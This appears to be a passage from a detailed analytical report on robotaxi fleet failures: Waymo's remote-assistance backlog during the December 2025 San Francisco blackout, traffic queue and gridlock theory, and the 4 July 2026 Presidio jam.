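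Running two designs is expensive. The operator has to test and repair both, and each gathers only half the fleet's experience, so rare defects take longer to find. Both designs can also fail together if they use the same cloud service. A city with several competing robotaxi companies gets some diversity without any company having to run two designs. The companies can have separate software, maps and servers, but their cars may still use the same mobile network and will drive through the same storms. Pony.ai and WeRide kept running after the Wuhan stoppage, but Pony.ai listed only other cities and WeRide named none, so this is weak evidence of how a rival's cars would have fared on the same roads.

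## Remote human helpers and the San Francisco blackout

In Wuhan, police and staff had to deal with Baidu's stalled cars one at a time. The intervention premise is that people can correct a failure before it grows. For a robotaxi fleet, that depends on how quickly cars ask for help and how quickly people can answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send requests faster than the company's staff could answer them.

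### What remote assistants can and cannot do

When a robotaxi's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstruction. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants respond to requests rather than watch the cars continuously. The car's software can reject their advice. These exchanges "typically last only seconds", according to a company letter to the US Senate quoted by The Verge. Particle News, which summarised the same letter, reported that the cars resolve most requests themselves before a person responds.

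The assistants are too far away to react to sudden danger in time. The median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip takes about 300 to 500 milliseconds, not counting the person's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla nevertheless told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

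Only Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The team's tool prompts the car to move forward at 2 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 17 seconds to cross a 15-metre junction.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, which left an average of less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride. That is enough if most rides need no help and the others need it at different times. But all seven companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their assistants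 intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how much spare capacity the companies have on a normal day.

Some stopped cars need a retrieval crew (roadside staff or a tow truck), such as those that have a flat battery or whose software keeps rejecting remote advice. The crew has to get through the traffic that the stopped car is blocking. If a retrieval takes half an hour and a remote request takes 30 seconds, a remote assistant can handle 60 requests in the time a crew takes to retrieve one car.

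### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns. The car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They presumably guard against cases where a signal only looks dark, perhaps because a lorry hides it or low sun washes it out, and cross traffic has a green light.

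The timeline comes mainly from two filings with the state regulator, Waymo's (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
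| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest volume of reports about driverless cars |
| The next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

Waymo had nearly five hours from when the first signals went dark until the backlog, and it then took almost another hour to suspend service. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives said PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They also said Waymo had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted to get passengers to their destinations.

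Suspending service did not clear the streets at once, because cars waiting for an answer still needed one and the others had to find somewhere to park. Waymo also seems to have been slow to tell the city about the suspension. According to Mass Transit's *CA*, Waymo's co-chief executive answered the mayor's first texts about blocked roads with a thumbs-up emoji, and later messages suggest that the mayor did not immediately learn of the suspension.

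### Counting stops and cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 cars.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most about 64 stops where it did not. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, but the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

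The number of retrievals is a poor measure of how many cars blocked roads. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported 63 cars stopped in intersections, but Waymo's retrievals include cars that had parked out of traffic. They also leave out any car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove away.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Fewer than one in four of those crossings could have involved a long stop, and the true share is lower because Waymo's count of long stops also includes those caused by congestion and other drivers. Each long stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

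### How a backlog grows

A remote assistance system that normally keeps up with demand can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so they can clear 140 requests a minute. Cars normally send 100 a minute, and the assistants keep up. If requests double to 200 a minute for 20 minutes, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,200. A car that joins at the end of the surge waits about nine minutes. When requests fall back to 100 a minute, the assistants can reduce the queue by only 40 a minute, so it takes another 30 minutes to clear.

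| Requests per minute during the 20-minute surge | Requests waiting at the end | Longest wait | Further time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Almost none | Usually seconds | Almost none |
| 150 | 200 | 1.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 3,200 | 23 minutes | 80 minutes |

A surge of 30% does almost no harm, while a surge of 100% leaves cars stopped for several minutes. So an operator could handle many small outages and still have little idea how it would cope with a large one. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked well in smaller outages.

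The real queue in San Francisco was almost certainly shorter than 1,200, because only 829 cars operated in the area and a car waiting for one answer probably doesn't send many more requests. A larger fleet with the same staff could have a longer queue.

The calculation also assumes that waiting cars don't create more work. But a car stopped at a junction can block the robotaxi behind it, whose software may then request help too. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised a Fast Company investigation.

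If each request leads on average to k further requests, the total is the original number multiplied by 1 / (1 − k). If k is 0.3, 110 original requests a minute become about 157, which is more than the 140 the assistants can clear. The value of k also rises with waiting time, because a car that stands for nine minutes blocks more vehicles than one that stands for 30 seconds. If k reaches 1, the assistants can't catch up until cars leave the road or no cars are left to get stuck.

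The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Suppose three robotaxis are stuck in a line and the last one sent its request first. An assistant who answers in order of arrival will tell the last car it can go while the cars ahead still block it, and it may send another request a minute later. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the blackout. He argued that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

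Normally, cars resolve many problems on their own before anyone replies to their requests for help. Waymo's filing indicates that this did not happen at dark signals, because cars that had requested confirmation waited for an assistant to respond.

### The burden on emergency services

San Francisco's emergency services were already busy with the blackout itself. Operators received 3,978 calls to 911, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual.

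City staff found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city believes many incidents went unrecorded because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. But residents may have been more likely than usual to report a stopped robotaxi, so the sevenfold increase is only a rough measure.

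The city identified three incidents in which Waymos hindered the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so other crews could get through. Dispatchers sent an ambulance to another call at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not include the patient's outcome.

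The third incident was at a fire near Grant Avenue. The first fire crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another crew. The city had sent driverless car companies a message at 5:32 p.m. telling them to avoid the area, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about the blockage was still on hold at 5:53.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that had delayed its responses to the cars. So the backlog both stopped cars in the road and kept dispatchers from getting them moved.

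The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

When a Waymo gets in their way, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker or microphone. If the company cannot reposition the car remotely, it can release control to the firefighters. Each step takes at least one person away from the emergency, and Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

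### Why the answers came late

Waymo says the trouble arose because too many cars requested confirmation at once. The timing fits, since the trouble began around 5 p.m., when requests rose, rather than at noon, when the first signals went dark. An overload would also explain why nearly all the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, but the long hotline calls in the city's records are consistent with overloaded staff.

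The number of dark signals does not fully explain the overload. If half of the 7,000 crossings took place in the busiest hour and each produced one request, assistants would have received about 58 requests a minute, less than half of the 140 that 70 assistants could clear at 30 seconds each. Unless the rest of the fleet was already taking up most of their time, many requests must have taken longer than 30 seconds or cars must have sent several for the same junction. Both are plausible at a dark, crowded junction. Fewer than 70 assistants may also have been on duty in December, since Waymo gave that figure in February.

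Soon after the blackout, Smith also suggested that companies might have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. Waymo later introduced what SFCTA called a "triage-type" system for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier arrangements needed improvement. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout did not appear to expose a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure".

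CBS News instead attributed the trouble to a 5G failure that cut the cars off from Waymo. Smith had also raised lost communications as a possibility. But Waymo answered requests, though late, and recalled its cars at 5:55 p.m., which it could not have done if the link had failed everywhere. A partial loss is harder to rule out. Mobile masts often have backup batteries that last only a few hours, so some masts could have failed late in the afternoon, when the trouble began. Waymo's filing does not mention a loss of communication, but it also includes no connection records.

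The cars may also have rejected the advice they received. Smith raised this possibility too, and Waymo confirms that its software can refuse a suggestion. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said at the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stopped car, but that could have many causes. Neither he nor Waymo reported that cars rejected advice during the blackout. Rejected advice might account for a few of the retrievals, but it doesn't fit well with the 96% of stops that ended without a retrieval.

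The best-supported explanation is therefore an overload of requests, probably made worse by slow handling and by cars blocking one another. Waymo could test this explanation by publishing how many requests it received each minute, how long each one waited for an answer, and whether the car followed that answer.

### Whether the human check was the weakness

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that people were the problem. He said the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but regulators had required a 5G connection. In his view, less human interference would make driverless cars safer.

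The blackout partly supports him. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals, and many of the cars that stopped were waiting for permission to do something the company had designed them to do. But Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks itself, and a rule requiring a connection does not by itself require a car to wait at a junction for an answer.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre and has advised the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backups. Her reason is that remote staff are there for when the automated system does not respond properly. Koopman says in the same article that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

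Whether the check is worth keeping depends on how often it prevents a mistake. If a car misjudges one dark signal in 1,000 and an assistant catches nine of every ten mistakes, the check would reduce mistakes over 7,000 crossings from seven to about one. That might not justify hundreds of long stops, especially since a car that treats the junction as a four-way stop will already have stopped and checked for traffic. If the car misjudged one signal in 50, the check would prevent about 126 mistakes, and few people would want to remove it.

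Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. The senator's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car was able to reject bad advice, but it followed this advice. More staff would shorten the queue but would not prevent this kind of error.

Riggs and Cummings could both be right about different requests. Routine confirmations at dark signals are a poor use of scarce staff during a blackout, but a car blocking an ambulance needs human help quickly. Removing the routine requests would free more staff for urgent ones.

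### Waymo's changes and what has happened since

Waymo's main fix lets staff mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there expect dark signals and send fewer confirmation requests. One decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate answers. But if staff mark too large a region, cars there might be too ready to treat a working signal as dark when they can't see its light.

The company also added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the queue example, the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute, so spotting the surge ten minutes earlier could keep 600 requests out of the queue if staff acted at once.

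Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, could not say how many people the company had added and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software.

From 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. During the blackout, calls to Waymo's hotline lasted five minutes on average. To meet the new standard during a surge, a company would probably need hotline staff who don't also answer requests from cars.

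San Francisco wanted a faster telephone line, and it also asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and public data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo had first claimed that its count of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily. In September 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling in the same proceeding, dealt with permits, airports and vehicle exemptions, but not emergency planning or the disclosure of stops.

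Waymos continued to interfere with emergency crews. KQED reported that on 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found continuing disruption to emergency responses. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's emergency management department still records dozens of incidents with Waymos every month, and the city now uses geofences, or electronic boundaries, to keep them away from large events. Cummings estimated that delays take an average of about 20 minutes to resolve.

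None of this tests the blackout repair directly, because the cars were not facing hundreds of dark signals. A monthly count of incidents is also weak evidence of whether Waymo is improving unless it accounts for the growth of the fleet. By the time of the Fast Company investigation, the fleet had passed 4,000 cars in 15 American cities. With 70 assistants on duty, there would be one for every 57 cars, but Waymo may have hired more.

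San Francisco's next large stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display near the Presidio (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of battery power while they waited and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote assistants can't move a car with a flat battery, so tow trucks had to get through the same congestion to reach them.

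## How a blocked lane becomes a jam, and what limits it

A robotaxi that stops in traffic takes up about five metres of one lane, but the queue behind it can grow to several kilometres. The damping premise is that such effects fade with distance and time, so that one stopped car does not disrupt a whole district. Whether they fade depends mostly on the spare capacity of the surrounding roads.

### How fast a queue grows

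Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, density is the number on each kilometre of road, and capacity is the highest flow the road can carry. Flow equals density times speed, so 3,000 vehicles an hour travelling at 60 km/h have a density of 50 per kilometre. A low flow can mean either an almost empty road or a crawling queue.

James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham in 1955, and Paul Richards independently in 1956, described traffic as a kind of fluid. In their theory, the boundary between free-flowing traffic and a queue moves like a shock wave in a gas. Every vehicle that reaches the boundary must enter the queue, which fixes the boundary's speed:

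w = (q₂ − q₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here q₁ and k₁ are the flow and density of the arriving traffic, and q₂ and k₂ are the flow and density in the queue. A negative speed means the tail of the queue moves against the direction of traffic.

Suppose a road has two lanes in one direction, a capacity of 3,600 vehicles an hour and a free speed of 60 km/h. In standstill traffic, the two lanes together hold 280 vehicles per kilometre. At a busy time, 3,000 vehicles an hour arrive. A robotaxi then stops in one lane for 20 minutes, and 1,500 vehicles an hour get past it in the other.

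In the simplest version of the theory, flow falls in a straight line from capacity to zero as density rises from 60 to 280. This puts the density of the queue at about 188 vehicles per kilometre, so

w = (1,500 − 3,000) / (188 − 50) ≈ −11 km/h

The tail is therefore 3.6 kilometres behind the robotaxi when the lane reopens, and it keeps moving back after that. Drivers at the front speed up first, and this recovery spreads backwards at about 16 km/h. It catches the tail after 39 minutes, nearly 11 kilometres from where the robotaxi stood. Until then, drivers reaching the tail still have to slow down, even though the robotaxi is gone.

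Traffic at the site of the blockage takes about 50 minutes to return to normal after the road reopens. During the blockage, 500 more vehicles arrived than got past, and this surplus shrinks by only 600 vehicles an hour.

The result is very sensitive to demand, as the same 20-minute blockage shows at other times of day.

| Vehicles arriving per hour | Length of the queue when the lane reopens | Further time to return to normal |
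|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | No queue | None |
| 2,000 | 1.1 km | 6 minutes |
| 2,500 | 2.3 km | 18 minutes |
| 3,000 | 3.6 km | 50 minutes |
| 3,400 | 4.8 km | More than 3 hours |

Damping is strong at midday and almost absent at the peak of rush hour, even though the car and its fault are the same. These figures are slightly optimistic, because queues on real roads often clear at a rate below the road's full capacity. If the reopened road carried 3,300 vehicles an hour instead of 3,600, the 50 minutes would become 100.

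Total delay also grows faster than the time the lane is blocked. At 3,000 vehicles an hour, drivers lose about 290 hours if the robotaxi blocks the lane for 20 minutes. If someone moves it after 10 minutes, drivers lose about 73 hours, because half as many vehicles are waiting and the disruption lasts half as long.

### Spillback and gridlock

Few city streets run for 3.6 kilometres without a junction. If the nearest junction is 150 metres behind the robotaxi, the tail of the queue reaches that junction in under a minute. Drivers who enter the junction without room to leave it then block the cross street. This effect, called spillback, delays people who were not going to use the blocked lane.

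Spillback lets a jam spread onto cross streets. A five-block queue on one street blocks five junctions, but a square grid has 61 junctions within five blocks of any given one. Not all of them will jam, because a queue grows only where traffic arrives faster than it can leave. In a busy district, though, that may be true of most streets.

Gridlock begins when the queues form a loop. For example, four one-way streets around a single block may each be full of cars waiting to turn into the next. The front car on each street is waiting for the back of the next queue to move, so none of them can go. Towing away the original robotaxi would not free any of these cars.

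A stopped robotaxi can be a local failure at 5:30 and no longer local by 5:45, once the queues behind it have formed a loop in which each blocks the next. Adaptive signals may not help, because giving more green time to the longest queue achieves nothing if the cars at its front have nowhere to go.

Most loops would not form if drivers entered a junction only when there was room on the far side. Britain marks some junctions with yellow boxes to enforce this rule. Engineers can also hold traffic outside a crowded district by shortening the green lights on the roads that lead in, which moves the queues to streets where they block less.

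### What ends a jam

Jams end partly because only so many people want to drive on a given evening, and most of them leave the road once they get home. In the worked case, if arrivals fell from 3,000 to 1,500 an hour when the lane reopened, the surplus would clear in 14 minutes instead of 50. So a jam that begins at 6 p.m. is usually gone by midnight, even if nobody manages it well.

Some drivers also leave the road before they reach the queue. If a sixth of all drivers do this, arrivals fall from 3,000 to 2,500 an hour, and the table gives a recovery time of 18 minutes.

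Detours help less when everyone chooses the same one. Suppose a parallel street has room for 1,000 extra vehicles an hour. If 1,000 of the 3,000 vehicles arriving each hour take it, the queue at the blockage grows by 500 an hour instead of 1,500. If a navigation app sends 2,100 there, a queue on the detour grows by 1,100 an hour while the main road carries 600 fewer vehicles an hour than it could. Drivers who stayed on the main road have an easy trip, and the app's next update may send everyone back to it.

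Removing the obstacle is the most direct remedy, and the square-law growth in delay makes early removal especially valuable.

### How many stopped cars would break up a city

The worked case has one stopped car. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates what would happen if hackers disabled many cars at once. The results do not depend on why the cars stop, so they also apply to a fleet halted by a defect.

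They first simulated a three-lane road on which randomly chosen cars stopped while the others tried to drive around them. Whether traffic stopped completely depended on the density of disabled cars and hardly at all on how busy the road was. The explanation is geometric. If two cars stop in neighbouring lanes within 14 metres of each other, there is no room to steer between them. For a two-lane road, the chance of at least one such barrier is

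P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^(n²)

where L is the length of the road, s is the 14-metre minimum and n is the number of disabled cars in each lane. With six per lane on a kilometre of road, the chance is about 60%. The formula closely matched both the simulations and recordings of real drivers' positions. It gives only about 10% for a 100-metre block with the same density of disabled cars, but a city has thousands of blocks.

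Vivek and colleagues then randomly marked each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked, using the formula's probabilities. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. That is roughly 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic.

| Disabled cars per kilometre of lane | Effect on Manhattan in the model |
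|---|---|
| Below about 10 | Small areas are cut off, and nearly every junction can still reach emergency services |
| About 13 | The street network splits into pieces |
| Above about 20 | Almost every street is blocked |
| Above about 30 | Only junctions that contain a hospital or fire station can reach one |

With up to about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of streets stayed open, but chance could still concentrate the blockages in one area. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

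These thresholds are far above anything robotaxis have caused so far. If the part of San Francisco that lost power in December 2025 had 1,000 kilometres of lanes, and all 829 Waymos that operated there had stopped at once, there would have been about 0.8 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a sixteenth of Manhattan's threshold. Ordinary crashes also fall far short of that threshold, since New York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous traffic accidents.

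However, the model is a poor guide to how many robotaxis can cause a serious jam. It places stopped cars at random and leaves out junctions because a random barrier would rarely fall inside one. Robotaxis often stop at junctions because dark signals or police officers there confuse them, and one car in the middle of a junction can obstruct two streets. The main calculation also covers only the immediate aftermath, before queues have built up. In a separate simulation of a grid like Manhattan's, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed at densities of disabled cars well below the threshold. They estimated that disruptive jams usually begin at about five disabled cars per kilometre of lane.

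By contrast, the formula overstates blockages on single-lane streets, because it counts all of them as blocked as soon as any cars are disabled, even though most would not contain a disabled car. This seems to affect few streets on the Manhattan map.

The four largest manufacturers each account for around 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, if hackers stopped one manufacturer's cars during rush hour, there would be an over 40% chance of splitting the road network, rising to over 95% if they stopped two manufacturers' cars. Dividing the connected cars among 20 separate communication networks would keep the chance below 10% if one of those networks failed. Dividing a robotaxi fleet among separate groups of servers likewise limits how many cars stop at once, which is necessary because damping can cope with only a few stopped cars.

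### A shortcut that slows everyone down

A jam can form without a stopped car. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every driver's trip longer, even if they all choose their routes sensibly.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same finish by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

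The drivers split evenly, because anyone on the busier route would save time by switching. Each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

The city then opens a very fast shortcut from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. At first, a driver who uses both narrow roads needs only about 40 minutes. Others switch until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads. Each road then takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes. Compared with before the shortcut opened, the 4,000 drivers together lose 1,000 hours on every trip.

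Closing the shortcut would restore the 65-minute trip. The average would be lowest, at 64.7 minutes, if just 500 drivers took the shortcut, but those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5. To achieve this, a navigation service would have to send seven in eight of its customers on a route 22.5 minutes slower than the shortcut.

Most navigation apps instead aim to give each driver the quickest route. The paradox depends on drivers finding the shortcut, and the apps help them find it. In a town where only locals know the shortcut, traffic may stay close to the better arrangement until an app shows it to everyone. A robotaxi company could in principle do better, since it chooses the routes for its whole fleet, but it has little reason to slow its own passengers' trips if other drivers then take the shortcut.

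Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, letting drivers choose their own fastest routes makes the average trip at most a third longer than the best possible routing would. In the example, it is 24% longer. Travel times on real roads near capacity rise more steeply than a straight line, so this limit may not hold at rush hour. Still, Braess's paradox by itself makes everyday trips slower but does not bring a city to a sudden stop.

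### Waves without a cause

Traffic can also jam on a road with no junctions and no choice of route. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues published an experiment in which they asked 22 drivers to circle a 230-metre track at a steady 30 km/h. At first the cars moved smoothly, about 10 metres apart. Small differences in speed then grew until some cars had to stop, and the resulting jam moved around the track at about 20 km/h in the opposite direction to the cars.

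Each driver reacts a moment late and brakes a little harder than the driver in front. A 1 km/h dip in speed grows to 19 km/h after 100 cars if each car makes it 3% larger, and shrinks to 0.05 km/h if each car makes it 3% smaller. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* when disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car. This damping depends on a single component, which controls the distance to the car ahead.

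Adaptive cruise control has performed this task in ordinary cars for years. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, George Gunter and colleagues (2020) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Mathematical models fitted to the data showed that none was string stable. The researchers then drove a line of identical cars with cruise control on. When the lead car changed speed by 6 mph, the disturbance grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, where the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

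Each of these systems worked correctly by the usual standard, keeping its own car at a safe distance, and the owner would not notice the wave growing behind the car. Testing one car is therefore a poor way to predict how a thousand of them will affect a motorway. Longer gaps would help, but other drivers tend to cut into them, so a manufacturer has a reason to keep them short.

The same kind of component can also remove waves. In *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Raphael Stern and colleagues repeated the ring experiment with more than 20 cars, one of which could drive itself. Waves formed reliably when people drove all the cars. The waves died down when the automated car switched to a wave-damping controller, which held a steadier speed by letting the gap ahead of it grow and shrink.

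One car can cancel the amplification from many others because each car multiplies the size of the disturbance it receives. If 19 drivers each enlarge a disturbance by 3%, together they enlarge it by 75%, and a twentieth car that cuts it by 43% returns it to its original size.

A ring track has no lane changes, and the automated car affects the same cars on every lap. In November 2022, a group of American universities and carmakers tested whether controlled cars could smooth traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 equipped cars in the morning traffic. The researchers reported signs of smoother driving near the controlled cars. Motorway traffic varies from day to day, so it is harder to tell how much of the smoothing those cars caused. Robotaxis could damp waves or strengthen them, depending on how their planning software sets the gap to the car in front.

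### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

In San Francisco's Independence Day jam, congestion disabled some robotaxis, which then prolonged the jam. The city usually launches its fireworks from a barge near Treasure Island, where spectators can use trains, trams and ferries. For the country's 250th anniversary, it launched them from the Golden Gate Bridge, and more than 100,000 people came. Kucera (2026) points out in *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* that the neighbourhoods near the bridge have no rail connection.

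The roads were full before the show began. At 8:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the start, the city's transport agency was telling people to find alternatives to its express shuttles, which were full and stopped in traffic. By 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or slower, which the company counts as gridlock (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*).

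Several other things reduced capacity. The bridge was closed, an emergency blocked the express bus lane on Van Ness Avenue for part of the evening, and a plan for dedicated bus lanes on Chestnut Street fell through, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. Waymo also blamed unplanned road closures in its statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*).

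The robotaxis then made the traffic worse. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that by the end of the show they "became immobilized in travel lanes" (quoted in Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). A line of them blocked Edie Road, a key connection in the Presidio. At Lake and Arguello streets, one disabled Waymo held up a row of others, which waited behind it instead of driving around. A resident described a queue of cars reaching far into the Presidio, where drivers slowly realised that the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one by one (quoted in SFist, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, 2026).

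Waymo confirmed that some of the batteries ran out but has not said how many. A robotaxi standing still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these together draw 3 kilowatts, the car uses 9 kilowatt-hours in three hours, about a tenth of the battery in one of Waymo's Jaguars. The cars that ran out were therefore probably already low on charge when they got stuck, perhaps after a busy day of trips, and the jam kept them from reaching a charger.

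A car with a flat battery blocks part of a lane, so the vehicles behind it stand for longer and more batteries run down. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic to the dead cars, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The removal time grew with the jam, instead of staying fixed as in the simple model of a blocked lane, and this weakened one of the main limits on how long a jam can last.

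The cars may also have been unable to reach their remote assistants. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that either lost communications or a shortage of remote assistants can leave cars stuck (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody has published evidence of which problem, if either, held up the cars that night.

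Estimates of the number of cars vary. ABC7 San Francisco reported that dozens were stranded and quoted a witness who saw about 20. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, put the number affected at around a dozen, and Waymo said "several".

How much the Waymos mattered is also disputed. Uber told the city's supervisors that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out. That is true, and the spillback arithmetic supports it, but Uber competes with Waymo. Kucera reports that the transport agency's director of streets, Viktoriya Wise, said the system "simply couldn’t handle the volume of people who showed up". Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things", though he wants the state to consider banning them during major events.

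The timing favours Wise's explanation for how the jam started, because traffic was at a standstill before the crowd tried to leave. The stalled robotaxis better explain why it lasted so long. For example, if 12,000 cars had to leave on roads that could carry 4,000 an hour, the last would get out after three hours. If stalled robotaxis cut the capacity to 3,000 an hour, it would take four. Drivers reported standstill traffic past 1:30 a.m., and some people spent over three hours stuck behind robotaxis, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which relayed a New York Times report. Without knowing how many robotaxis stalled and where, nobody can work out how much longer they made the jam last.

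The usual limits eventually ended the jam. The crowd was finite, and there was less other traffic at night. Only robotaxis low on charge could add to the number of dead cars, and human drivers could pass any dead car that left a gap.

Lurie asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, change routes and service in real time, share live data with cities and show through testing that their cars can handle large events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served World Cup games and the Super Bowl. On 18 July, two weeks after the fireworks, another power cut affected traffic signals in San Francisco. This time Waymo paused part of its service to avoid a repeat, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*.

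## Comparison with air traffic control, power grids, markets and flood barriers

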